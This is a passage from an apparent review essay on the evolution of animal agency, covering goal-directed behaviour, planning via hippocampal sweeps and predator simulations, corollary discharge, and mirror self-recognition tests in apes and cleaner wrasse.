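The chicks seem clearly to fail the belief criterion, because they kept approaching the food even though this made it retreat. Allen and Bekoff replied that success on around 30 per cent of trials might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with the case of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a signal for food and then lost the food whenever it pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, but the returning food made it peck again, and it went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. A bird that understood the effect of its pecking would have kept holding back.

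That answer is convincing about the pigeon's pecking, but neither experiment shows that birds can't act for goals. Approaching food and pecking at signals for it are the responses most likely to be automatic, and the chicks had little experience of walking. Mammals have similar responses. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, notes that rats will approach and touch a lever that signals food even after the food has lost its value. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, say that rodents, primates and some birds have shown that they know what their actions cause.

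### Fish and insects

Fish and reptiles aren't on Burton and Balleine's list, but it is a short list in a review, not a survey, so their case is best treated as undecided. Goldfish can learn chains of signals, as described earlier. This means they learn which events go together, which they could do without knowing what their actions cause.

The insect evidence is better, though it also comes mostly from experiments with signals. In experiments that Mizunami reviews, crickets that had gone three days without water learned that a smell meant water. After four pairings of smell and water, they preferred the smell when they were thirsty, but not when they had drunk their fill before the test. After four pairings a day for three days, they preferred it whether or not they were thirsty. Twelve pairings in a single day didn't have the full effect, so the spacing of the training mattered as well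 as the amount.

This resembles the rats' change from goal-directed action to habit, but the crickets had learned about a smell rather than an action. Mizunami's own model also explains the result more simply. In the model, a newly learned response occurs only if certain neurons are active, and drinking keeps them inactive. After long training, the response no longer depends on them. A cricket that isn't thirsty could therefore fail to respond to a water signal even if it never expects water to follow.

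Researchers have tested honeybees with a method closer to that of the 1981 rat experiment. In *Toxic but Drank*, bees first learned to associate a smell with sugar. Some then received sugar on their antennae followed by an unpleasant liquid, while others received the two at unrelated times. According to Mizunami, a later study found that pairing sugar with bitter quinine significantly reduced bees' response to the smell. This is good evidence that the response depended on the sugar's current value to the bees. Because it was a response to a smell, it tests something like the desire criterion but not the belief criterion.

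Fruit flies change their choices according to how often each one is rewarded. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* found that a learning rule with an expected reward best fitted most flies' choices. But the expected reward in such a rule can be a single stored number, as in the formula for habit, and the experiment didn't devalue the reward.

None of these insect experiments made the food from one action unwanted, kept another food as a control and then tested the action without reward, so they don't support Jablonka and Ginsburg's claim that unlimited associative learning implies goal-directed behaviour. There is even less evidence for simpler animals. Mizunami notes that it is unknown whether planarian flatworms' responses to signals depend on the reward's current value. The sea slug *Aplysia*, which learns by strengthening its existing reflexes,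 seems to form a direct link from stimulus to response.

### Tomasello's four types of agent

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello builds a larger evolutionary scheme on a different idea of goals, which starts from feedback control. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a target and runs the heating until they match. An agent, in his model, also has a goal, perceives how far the situation is from it and acts to close the gap, but it decides among actions and attends to whatever matters for the goal. He argues that the ancestors of humans added further layers of control, one after another.

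| Type of agent | Animals | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates, with lizards as a living example | Flexible pursuit of goals, and the ability to hold back |
| Intentional | Early mammals, with squirrels as a living example | An executive layer that compares possible actions before choosing |
| Rational | Early great apes | A further layer that monitors the animal's own decisions, and an understanding of causes |
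| Socially normative | Early humans | Shared goals, and standards that people hold one another to |

Tomasello's terms don't match Heyes and Dickinson's. A lizard can be goal-directed in his sense without having shown that it knows what its actions cause. Hershberger's chicks, for example, had a goal and a working feedback loop, yet they kept chasing food that their own approach was driving away. In Hershberger's explanation, a chick selects which object to bring closer, and feedback control automatically moves its legs to reduce the distance. In the moving alley, the same loop increased the distance, and the chick ran faster. Under his theory, a control system can reorganise itself when this happens, but Hershberger saw no sign of it.

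Tomasello's second type fits the evidence from mammals fairly well, since rats and mice combine what they know about an action with how much they value its result, but the boundary between this type and his first is harder to defend. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, long before the first mammals. If some birds also know what their actions cause, either that ancestor already did or the ability evolved more than once. Tomasello could accept that it evolved more than once, because he is tracing the human line, not ranking all living animals. But then we could not use the ability to tell whether an animal belongs to his second type or his first.

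Insects raise a similar problem for the executive layer. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* collects evidence that bees and ants can suppress responses, switch between rules and update what they have learned. In black garden ants, for example, conflicting cues interfered with each other, much as people are slow to name the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour. Bumblebees first learned a rule about how stimuli were related, but after long training they switched to the simpler method of repeating whatever had just worked.

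Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, would question both sides of this comparison. They argue that executive control, planning and reasoning are concepts taken from human psychology, and that researchers who look for them in other species end up ranking those species by their resemblance to people. They ask why biologists wonder whether crows are feathered apes but never whether apes are wingless crows. Complicated behaviour can also come from simple mechanisms that suit a particular body. This is a serious objection to treating Tomasello's types as a general scale of agency. It has less force against the devaluation test, which doesn't require an animal to resemble a human and only measures whether a particular action changes when the value of its result changes.

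Tomasello's last type of agency depends on people acting together. Two people who agree to move a table have a joint goal, know that they share it, take different roles and may reproach each other for walking off. Whole groups do something similar through conventions and institutions. Critics reply that chimpanzees and orangutans may also make joint commitments and follow conventions. A common answer is that it would then be hard to explain why these apes have no culture of the human kind. But they could have versions of these abilities that are too weak to let tools and customs improve over many generations. The difference would then be one of degree.

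### A step between species?

Habit and goal-directed control look like two distinct kinds of mechanism, but a rat can use both at once, which makes it less clear that some lineage stepped from one to the other. Mizunami stresses that the change in rats isn't all-or-none, because both kinds of control contribute early and late in training. Balleine and colleagues' rats even responded differently to devaluation in two parts of the same sequence.

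The numerical example shows how a mixture of this kind could mislead. Suppose a rat acts on a weighted average of the stored value of 5 and the computed value of −2. If the computed value's weight is 0.6, the average is 0.8, and the rat stops pressing and grooms instead. If the weight is 0.5, the average is 1.5, and it keeps pressing. Two animals that differ only slightly would give opposite results on a pass-or-fail test, and so could two species.

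There could still be a step between having no knowledge of what actions cause and having some. Computing a value requires a record of outcomes, and a lineage that stored only *Q* would have no such record to give more weight to. But intermediates are plausible. An animal might store separate values for an action when hungry and when full, and then behave sensibly in both states as long as it had tried the action in both. Rats can do more than this, because they only need to taste the food in the new state, without pressing the lever again. Another animal might know what a few important actions bring about and perform the rest by habit. Even a small ability to predict outcomes would save an animal from working for food it no longer wanted, so natural selection could have favoured each improvement.

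## Planning by simulating what might happen

A rat that knows what pressing a lever produces can work out how valuable that action is. Finding a way through a maze is harder because it takes a series of actions, and the value of each depends on where the last one left the rat. An animal could solve this by simulation. It would predict where one action would lead from its present situation, then where a second would lead from there, and so on until it predicted a good or bad outcome. After simulating several series of actions, it would take the first step of the best one. Dennett's Popperian creatures choose actions this way.

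Simulating every possible future takes much more work with each extra step. An animal with four possible moves at every step has 4,096 possible sequences of six moves and about 268 million of fourteen. It has to stop after a few steps or skip most of the possibilities, whereas a habit takes the same small effort however distant the reward is. Planning is useful only if it improves the animal's choices enough to make up for the extra time and brain tissue it needs.

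Most of the research below concerns agency. It doesn't show whether an animal experiences the futures it represents.

### A rat at a fork

A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and turns its head one way and then the other. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try each path without walking down it. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, Tolman described three phases. At first rats choose more or less at random and don't pause. Then they pause often while their choices improve. Once they are choosing almost perfectly, they stop pausing. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* adds that rats pause more when the options are close in value, and start pausing again if the rewards change.

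Recordings from the hippocampus suggest what may be happening in the brain:

1. Many neurons in the hippocampus, called place cells, each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. After recording around a hundred of them in a moving rat, researchers can infer a location from which cells are firing.
2. Activity in the hippocampus rises and falls roughly eight times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within each cycle, cells for the rat's present location tend to fire first and cells for places further ahead fire later. The inferred location runs ahead of the rat and then jumps back. Researchers call each run a theta sweep.
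3. Near a fork, one sweep may follow the left path and the next the right. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that the two paths alternated steadily, one in each cycle.
4. As the choice becomes a habit, the sweeps down the arms of the maze disappear, as Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) describe in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*.

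The rat may be imagining each path in turn and comparing them, but the sweeps could also accompany a decision it makes in some other way.

### Does the activity guide the choice?

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed 137,651 sweeps from five rats in a maze of raised platforms. A rat waited on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rose, stepped onto one, and repeated this until it reached an unmarked goal. It often had to move sideways or away from the goal, so the researchers could separate the direction of the goal from the direction the rat was moving or facing. The sweeps mostly pointed towards the goal. In the last five seconds of waiting, they pointed there more consistently before correct choices than before errors, even allowing for distance.

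This links the sweeps to good decisions, but only as a correlation in five rats. The rats also didn't yet know which platforms would rise, so they can't have been comparing them. Sweeps that point to the goal may help a rat keep its destination in mind rather than try out routes.

Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, give a simpler explanation of the alternation at forks. The medial entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, produces its own sweeps, which alternate between left and right even during sleep. Nakano and colleagues simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze, with entorhinal sweeps that pointed 20 degrees to either side regardless of the walls. When they inferred locations by the usual method, the hippocampal sweeps appeared to run down the two arms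 alternately. They then found the same alternation in recordings from real rats, on return journeys and at corners where the rat could go only one way.

Alternation is therefore weak evidence that a rat is weighing its options. The sweeps Kay and colleagues recorded also didn't predict which way the rat would go. In a related task, *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* found sequences in the prefrontal cortex that did predict the choice, while hippocampal sequences kept representing both options. The hippocampus might supply the possibilities and the prefrontal cortex choose between them.

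When a rat is still, its hippocampus also produces rapid sequences called replay, some of which combine places in ways the rat has never experienced. *The hippocampus as a generative model* reports that replay predicted the rat's next path in one task but was unrelated to the next choice in another, where it represented previously rewarded places and places the rat hadn't visited recently. Such replay might improve later decisions without guiding the current one.

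Experiments that interfere with the brain provide better evidence. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, damaged the hippocampus in rats and found that they chose less accurately when the location of a reward kept changing. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* describes an experiment in which temporarily silencing part of the hippocampus made rats' choices less model-based. These results show that the hippocampus contributes to such choices, but it does many things besides producing sweeps.

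*Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* describes a more specific experiment, in which Robbe and Buzsáki gave rats a drug that acts on cannabinoid receptors. The place cells still represented locations almost normally, but the timing between them broke down, and the rats did much worse at a task that required them to remember their last turn. They recovered when the drug wore off. This is the best evidence here that the order of firing matters, although the drug could have impaired memory or attention in other ways.

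Not all flexible navigation depends on this activity. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals could take new routes to a familiar goal when the hippocampus was not working. It is also hard to show that replay causes a choice, because what an animal already intends to do affects what it replays, as *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* points out. Rats probably use hippocampal sequences to make decisions, but none of these experiments changed a rat's choice by redirecting a sweep.

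### Longer sight and a moving predator

If rats can plan, something must have made planning advantageous for their ancestors. MacIver, Schmitz and colleagues (2017), in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates*, suggest that the move from water to land did this by letting animals see much further. Northwestern University's *Vision, Not Limbs, Led Fish Onto Land 385 Million Years Ago* (2017) reports that the team measured 59 fossils and found that the average eye socket grew from 13 to 36 millimetres around the time of the transition. The growth took 12 million years and began well before fins became limbs.

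Even clear water soon blocks the view, so larger eyes would have helped little under water. But a fish that raised its eyes above the surface could see about 70 times further. MacIver and colleagues argue that such animals hunted like crocodiles and that the sight of prey on land favoured the evolution of limbs. Seeing further also gave animals time to consider where to go when they saw a predator across a clearing, instead of having to react at once like a fish that spots one a body length or two away.

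*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) tested the second part of this idea in a simulation. A prey animal had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, at least fourteen moves away, while a predator hunted it. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random.

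Some of the prey planned by simulating up to 5,000 future situations before each move, including the predator's likely responses. This let them look about six moves ahead. Other prey relied on habit. They chose a complete path that had previously brought a planner to safety, favoring paths that had worked before, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

In the simulation of open water, Mugan and MacIver varied how far the prey could see, from one to five squares. On land, the prey could see any distance unless an obstacle blocked the view, and the researchers varied the number of obstacles. They measured clutter by entropy, converted here to the approximate share of squares blocked.

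| Surroundings | Squares blocked | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | None | No significant difference |
| Land, little clutter | 0 to 5% | No significant difference |
| Land, moderate clutter | 8 to 15% | Planners did better (*P* < 0.0001) |
| Land, heavy clutter | 19 to 32% | No significant difference |

In the open, the prey's best route nearly always ran along the edge, so habit worked as well as planning. In heavy clutter, there were few routes to choose from. In moderate clutter, prey could hide or double back, and the best move depended on where the predator was. Planners there still needed long sight, because those that Mugan and MacIver limited to seeing between one and five squares did no better than far-sighted prey that relied on habit.

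Gradual changes in an animal's surroundings could therefore make planning worthwhile quite suddenly. Suppose the brain tissue needed for planning lowers an animal's chance of survival by five percentage points. As the species comes to see farther, the benefit of planning rises from two points to four, then six, then eight. Natural selection works against planning at four points and favours it at six, even though the surroundings have changed no faster than before. The advantage appears suddenly, but a lineage might still take millions of years to evolve the ability.

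Mugan and MacIver compared their grids with natural habitats by measuring the gaps between obstacles. Planning had a clear advantage in the 139 grids that resembled land, but not in the 70 that resembled open coastal water or the 42 that resembled reefs and salt marshes. Planning helped most in grids that looked like savanna, with patches of cover and open ground.

The simulation favored planners by giving them a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator. It also understated what habit can do, because a real animal acting from habit can respond to a predator that changes direction. The results show that planning can help animals on land, but not how much it helped early land animals.

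The simulations also reveal a difficulty for the idea that planning evolved gradually. In open water, seeing farther didn't detectably help prey that simulated only 100 situations before a move, but it greatly helped prey that simulated 1,000. A slight ability to plan may therefore have been useless against a moving predator. Mugan and MacIver think planning probably began with easier problems, such as working out how to get past a predator's den in new territory. Because the den doesn't move, planning even a short way ahead could help, and the animal could later turn the route into a habit. Planning also didn't have to be constant. Simulated prey that planned only when entering and crossing well-connected areas, and used habit elsewhere, survived about as often as prey that always planned.

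### When it pays to use information

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, analyse a similar threshold for a much simpler ability, responding to a signal at all. Their example is a jellyfish that could protect itself from predators by always swimming fast. Alternatively, it could grow touch receptors and flee only when they detect something, which saves energy but means that it sometimes misses a predator. The receptors are worth having if

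*γ*Φ(*x* + *y*/2) − Φ(*x* − *y*/2) > *κy*

Here *y* is the quality of the receptors, and *x* is how reluctant the jellyfish is to flee. The first Φ term is the chance that it stays calm when there is no predator, and the second is the chance that it misses a real one. The parameter *γ* is the penalty for always fleeing needlessly, as a fraction of the penalty for missing every predator, and *κ* is the penalty for each unit of receptor quality.

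In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, *γ* is 0.5 and *κ* is 0.1. With the best value of *x* for each receptor quality, a jellyfish with receptors of quality 0.5 is worse off by 0.04 than with none, where 1 is the loss from missing every predator. At quality 1 it is only slightly worse off, and at quality 2 it gains 0.08. The receptors would have to be better to help a jellyfish that was too slow to flee, so a new receptor has a better chance of spreading in animals that flee at the slightest touch.

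The outcome can also depend on a population's history. If predators become deadlier, a population with good receptors evolves better ones, but a population with poor receptors loses them and goes back to swimming fast all the time. Turner and colleagues didn't model planning, but if planning has a similar threshold, two lineages facing the same change in their surroundings could end up very different because one was already slightly better at predicting what would happen.

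### Jays, ravens and cuttlefish

Western scrub-jays hide food and retrieve it later. In 2007, Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues kept jays in one of two compartments on alternate mornings and gave them breakfast in only one. When the birds unexpectedly got nuts to hide one evening, they put more of them in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast. They hadn't hidden food there before, so earlier rewards for hiding it there can't explain their choice. But *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) notes the objection that specialised memory in birds that store food may explain such results. A jay could tend to hide food where it has been hungry, without simulating the next morning.

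Ravens don't depend on stored food in the same way, and Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested them on less natural tasks. The birds learned to drop a stone into a device for food and to exchange a bottle cap for food with a person. Later they had to choose between the useful object and several useless ones, and could use it only after 15 minutes or, in another test, 17 hours. They usually chose the useful object, often even when they could have taken a small treat instead. In an earlier experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, orangutans and bonobos saved tools for up to 14 hours.

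Lind asked whether associative learning could produce the same behaviour. His model stores the value *v* of each action in a given situation and the value *w* of each situation or object. After an action leads to a new situation, the model updates them as follows:

Δ*v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the new situation, such as the value of tasting food, and *w*′ is its learned value. When a raven gives a bottle cap to a person and gets food, the sight of the person gains value. The next time the raven picks up a cap and then sees the person, picking up the cap gains value too. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and trainers rely on it when they reward an animal with a click.

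In Lind's simulation, the learning rate *α* was 0.2, the main reward was worth 6 and the small treat 2. If we ignore the slight cost he gave each action, the value of picking up the cap rises from 1 to about 3 after eight successful rounds of training, and to almost 6 after 35. A simulated raven then prefers the cap to the treat because picking up the cap has a higher value. It doesn't need to imagine using the cap later, and a long delay makes little difference because the stored values last.

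The model matched the main patterns in both studies and reproduced the ravens' advantage over the apes. Lind attributes that advantage partly to the ravens' longer training and to their chance to learn that the other objects were useless. The model underestimated the ravens' success with the stone and fitted the last ape experiment poorly. Without conditioned reinforcement, it couldn't reproduce the results at all. Lind concludes only that associative learning can't be ruled out. *Great apes can defer exchange* makes a similar concession about its own experiment. Chimpanzees and orangutans kept an object to exchange later, but they may have done so because training had made the object itself rewarding.

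In a 2020 experiment, Pauline Billard and colleagues found a similar result in cuttlefish. The cuttlefish ate fewer crabs during the day when shrimp, which they prefer, came every evening than when shrimp came unpredictably. This behaviour is flexible, but an animal could learn it from repeated days of the same routine. Lind points out that shore crabs and bluegill sunfish also learn to refuse poor food when better food is plentiful.

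The scrub-jay experiment is the hardest of these to explain by conditioned reinforcement, while the raven, ape and cuttlefish results are weaker evidence of simulation. Lind recommends testing animals without reward, as in outcome devaluation, so that they can't learn the right answer during the test. Researchers could also use tests that require animals to combine things they learned separately, in a way that has never brought them food.

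### Bennett's five breakthroughs and the birds

Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, makes simulation one of five steps on the way from the first bilaterians to humans:

1. Steering, in early bilaterians: moving towards good things and turning away from bad ones.
2. Reinforcing, in early vertebrates: learning which actions bring reward, without simulating their results.
3. Simulating, in early mammals: trying out actions internally before taking them.
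4. Mentalizing, in early primates: representing what oneself and others think and want.
5. Speaking, in early humans.

Bennett compares a breakthrough to the arrival of electricity in houses. Builders installed wires, switches and circuit boards, which together provided one new capability with many uses, such as lighting and telephones. He thinks many changes in the brain similarly combined to produce each new capability. The comparison explains how small changes could add up to a large one but, as Bennett acknowledges, evolution can't prepare for future uses the way electricians can when they lay wires years before anyone switches on a light.

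Bennett doesn't count every use of a mental map as simulation, since a fish might use its map only to head for the next place linked with reward. Nor does he take passing a devaluation test as proof of planning, because an animal could pass by using stored values that depend on hunger. He therefore places more weight on pausing at choice points, which researchers have seen in rodents, monkeys and people. Pausing isn't conclusive either, given the doubts about theta sweeps.

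Planning in birds wouldn't refute the scheme, because Bennett traces only the human line and says that convergent evolution "is not the exception, but the rule". Mugan and MacIver report that planning in birds depends on regions corresponding to the mammalian hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. The common ancestor of birds and mammals may have had a simple form of the ability, or each group may have adapted these regions for planning separately. Mugan and MacIver find less evidence of planning in living reptiles, which slightly favours separate origins, but few researchers have looked for it in reptiles.

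The dates are a bigger problem for combining Bennett's scheme with the visual-range hypothesis. Vertebrates were seeing long distances through air more than 150 million years before the first mammals. If planning began with mammals, seeing far can't have been enough to produce it. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning also required larger brains and warm blood, which speeds up neurons. Birds and mammals have both. Cuttlefish are cold-blooded and live in water, so if they do plan, planning requires neither land nor warm blood. Mugan and MacIver note that cephalopods and jumping spiders, the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning, have unusually sharp sight.

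In *The Futures of the Past: The Evolution of Imaginative Animals*, Zacks, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2022) treat imagination as a transition beyond unlimited associative learning. Their claim concerns both experience and agency. On their account, an imaginative animal can use memories of past events to represent events that haven't happened. Replay in rats includes new combinations of familiar places, so rats may have part of this ability, but replay alone doesn't show that they experience anything like imagining.

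Simulation could have evolved by degrees, with animals looking one step ahead, then two, then three, but the change from one step to two may have been larger than any that followed. An animal looks one step ahead when it works out the value of an action from its likely result. To look two steps ahead, its brain has to use that prediction as the starting point for another. A brain that can predict only from what is actually in front of it can't do that, however accurate its predictions are.

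## Self-models, from cancelling one's own movements to knowing what one knows

Planning requires an animal to predict where its actions will take it. Animals also make faster, simpler predictions about what their own movements will cause them to see, hear or feel in the next instant. These predictions are a basic kind of self-model, an internal representation that a system has of its own body, actions or knowledge. Researchers also credit some animals with recognising themselves in mirrors, and some with metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own knowledge or uncertainty and act on it. An animal that does well on one test of these abilities can do badly on another, so it is hard to rank them on a single ladder with humans at the top.

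### Subtracting one's own movements

When an animal moves, its senses respond to the movement as well as to events around it, and a receptor can produce the same signal in both cases. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that nervous systems tell the two apart with a copy of the command to the muscles. Roger Sperry called a related idea corollary discharge, and researchers now often use his term.

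*A History of Corollary Discharge* describes an example in mormyrids, African fish that produce weak electric pulses. A mormyrid also has receptors that detect the electric fields of other animals, and its own pulses set them off. The fish solves this problem in four steps:

1. Its brain issues the command for a pulse and sends a related signal to a sensory area.
2. The sensory area uses this signal to produce a "negative image", the opposite of the response that a pulse usually causes.
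3. The receptors respond to the pulse and to anything else nearby.
4. The response and the negative image add together, leaving only what the fish didn't predict.

Suppose the fish's own pulse causes a response of 5 units and nearby prey adds 2. Subtracting the predicted 5 from the total of 7 leaves the 2 units caused by the prey. If the fish ignored these receptors during each pulse, it would miss the prey.

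The prediction also has to change with the surroundings. If the fish moves to water where its pulse causes a response of 6, subtracting the old prediction of 5 leaves 1 unit even when nothing is there. If the fish corrects its prediction by a fifth of the error after each pulse, the prediction rises to 5.2, then 5.36, then 5.49, and approaches 6. The Rescorla-Wagner rule for conditioning uses the same kind of correction. A system like this learns to cancel whatever reliably follows the command, so it doesn't strictly separate self from world. If an experimenter added an outside signal after every pulse, the fish would learn to cancel that too.

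*A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes these signals as ubiquitous in the animal kingdom. When a cricket chirps, a single neuron carries a signal that suppresses its hearing, which keeps its own song from desensitizing its ears. People's auditory cortex responds less to their own voice as they speak than to a recording of it. This difference largely disappears if researchers distort the voice while the person is speaking, so the brain must be predicting how the voice should sound. The difference is smaller in people with schizophrenia, which may help explain why some of them believe that someone else caused sensations they produced themselves.

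Corollary discharge has uses other than cancellation. Ji, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2021), in *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit*, found that the movement circuit of the nematode *C. elegans* sends feedback to a neuron that processes temperature, which helps the worm keep up its current movement as it navigates. Skandalis, Lunsford and Liao (2021), in *Corollary discharge enables proprioception from lateral line sensory feedback*, propose that swimming fish use such signals to reshape what they feel from the water, so that they can sense how their own bodies are bending. The signal is very widespread, but its uses range from a simple switch to a detailed, learned prediction.

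Nicholas Humphrey has suggested that corollary discharge is critical to creating conscious experience, according to *Sharing the World*. But the subtraction described above could take place without any experience. The value of corollary discharge for agency is clearer, because separating self-caused sensations from the rest saves an animal from the false associations mentioned in the argument for unlimited associative learning. Godfrey-Smith's gradualist account also uses this distinction.

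### Gallup's mark test

To recognise its reflection, an animal has to connect what it sees in the mirror with its own body. Gallup's *Chimpanzees* (1970) introduced the standard test. Distillations' *Extended Family* (2026) describes how he gave four chimpanzees about ten days with a mirror. At first they threatened their reflections, but after a few days they were using the mirror to groom themselves and pick food from their teeth. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put odourless red dye on an eyebrow and an ear, where they could see it only in the mirror. All four touched the marks. Two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror didn't inspect their marks within 30 minutes, and macaques that Gallup tested the same way treated their reflections as strangers.

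Gallup concluded that chimpanzees are self-aware, which he later defined as being able to become the object of one's own attention. He thought this implied the ability to reflect on one's goals, imagine one's own future and understand what others think. These claims cover both experience and agency, and they go far beyond the observation that a chimpanzee touched its eyebrow.

In 1981 B. F. Skinner and his colleagues rewarded three pigeons for using a mirror to find and peck at marks on the walls of their enclosure. The pigeons then used the mirror to peck at marks on their chests, which a bib hid from their view. Gallup replied that we can learn nothing about animals that pass the mirror test untrained by studying animals trained to pass it, and later researchers could not replicate the pigeon result. Others have reported that dolphins, magpies and an elephant passed without training, though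 two other elephants failed and the one that passed ignored her marks when retested. Only about 40 per cent of 97 chimpanzees passed. Failure is hard to interpret, because an animal might recognise itself but not care about the mark.

### A fish that scrapes its throat

The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, so it has good reason to notice a small brown spot. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Kohda, Hotta and colleagues put mirrors in the tanks of ten wrasse. Seven attacked their reflections at first. The attacks died away over the next few days, and the fish began moving oddly in front of the mirror, for example by swimming upside down. The researchers then injected brown marks under the skin of eight fish, marking four of them on the throat. Three of those four scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank or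 a rock, 37 times in total. None scraped its throat when the mark was transparent or the mirror was covered. The researchers disregarded face scraping because some fish had done it before they had coloured marks.

The primatologist Frans de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, objected that the wrasse may have felt the injected mark. Rhesus monkeys don't respond to a mark they can only see, but Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, found that monkeys with head implants examined themselves in mirrors. De Waal thought the wrasse had passed a similar "felt mark test". He also pointed out that many fish scrape themselves in this fixed way, so scraping is weaker evidence than behaviour an animal shows only at a mirror. Gallup and Anderson (2020), in *Self-Recognition in Animals*,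 maintained that only humans and some great apes had given convincing evidence of self-recognition. They suggested that the wrasse scraped themselves because they saw a mark on what looked like another fish, much as people yawn when they see someone else yawn.

Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues tested these objections with new fish in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022). The table combines their results with those from 2019.

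| Mark on the throat | What the fish could see | Fish that scraped their throats |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | Mirror | 17 of 18 |
| Brown | No mirror | 0 of 18 |
| Transparent | Mirror | 0 of 12 |
| Blue or green | Mirror | 0 of 6 |
| Brown | A neighbour with a brown mark | 0 of 6 |
| Brown | Mirror, for the first time | 5 of 9 |

The researchers injected the mark about three millimetres deep in another six fish. These fish scraped their throats about equally often with and without a mirror, which suggests that the usual, shallower mark didn't irritate the others.

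The experiment with neighbours is the best reply to the critics. Each fish had a mark it might have felt and could see a similar mark on another fish, yet none scraped. Unlike a neighbour, a reflection moves exactly as the fish does, so the wrasse probably used that match, or something they had learned from it. But all these experiments come from the same laboratory in Osaka, and Gallup and Anderson had asked for repeated studies, ideally by other laboratories.

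### Faces, sizes and first encounters

The fish might pass the mark test without a lasting image of itself, by noticing that the reflection moves when it moves and working out from this where the spot is. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* by showing ten wrasse still photographs, before the fish had seen a mirror and after they had passed the mark test.

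| Photograph | Attacks in five minutes, before | Attacks in five minutes, after |
|---|---|---|
| The fish itself | 24.5 | 1.4 |
| A stranger | 26.6 | 20.2 |
| Its own face on a stranger's body | – | 2.1 |
| A stranger's face on its own body | – | 19.0 |

The fish had evidently learned their own faces and could recognise them without seeing them move. They might have taken the face for that of a familiar, harmless fish, so the researchers also showed eight of them photographs of a familiar neighbour. The fish attacked the neighbour's photograph an average of 9.1 times and their own 1.5 times. In another test, six of eight fish scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown mark, but none did after seeing a marked photograph of a familiar fish. This last result is the most striking but the weakest, because one fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes and three fish scraped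 only once.

*Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* (Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues, 2024) found that eight wrasse became less aggressive towards photographs of larger and equal-sized rivals after a week with a mirror. Seven wrasse without a mirror stayed aggressive towards all sizes. The researchers concluded that the mirror had given the fish a mental image of their own size. But wrasse usually fight their reflections at first, and these fish may have learned only that a rival the size of their reflection fights back just as hard. A group of fish living next to a real rival of equal size would have been a useful control.

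Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours, after they had stopped attacking the reflection and spent some time looking at it from different angles. The odd movements that earlier researchers had interpreted as testing the reflection mostly came on later days, and Sogawa and colleagues now think the fish were exploring how mirrors work. Three fish carried pieces of shrimp upwards, dropped them beside the mirror and followed them down.

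Sogawa and colleagues take this speed as evidence that the fish already had a sense of self. That seems too strong, because a quick response can still be learned. When five of nine fish did much the same in 2022, the researchers also wrote that the result could support either side. They said they needed to observe unmarked fish during their first hours with a mirror, but in 2025 they again marked all nine.

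### One line or many levels?

Gallup separated the great apes from other animals, writing in 1970 of a "qualitative psychological difference among primates", and Anderson and Gallup (2011) still discussed a possible cognitive divide. De Waal called this a "Big Bang" theory of self-awareness. He argued that complex abilities evolve in small steps from simpler ones that many species share, so we shouldn't expect an all-or-nothing difference between apes and monkeys.

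De Waal suggested that self-awareness might instead develop in layers, like an onion. All animals need some sense of themselves. A monkey jumping to a branch, for example, has to judge whether the branch will bear its weight. Beyond this minimum, animals differ in how they react to mirrors. A robin may repeatedly attack its reflection in a window, while cats and dogs learn to ignore theirs. Monkeys can use a mirror to find hidden objects, and they don't seem to take their reflection for a stranger: female capuchins made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with an unfamiliar monkey. De Waal placed the wrasse at about the level of monkeys and below apes.

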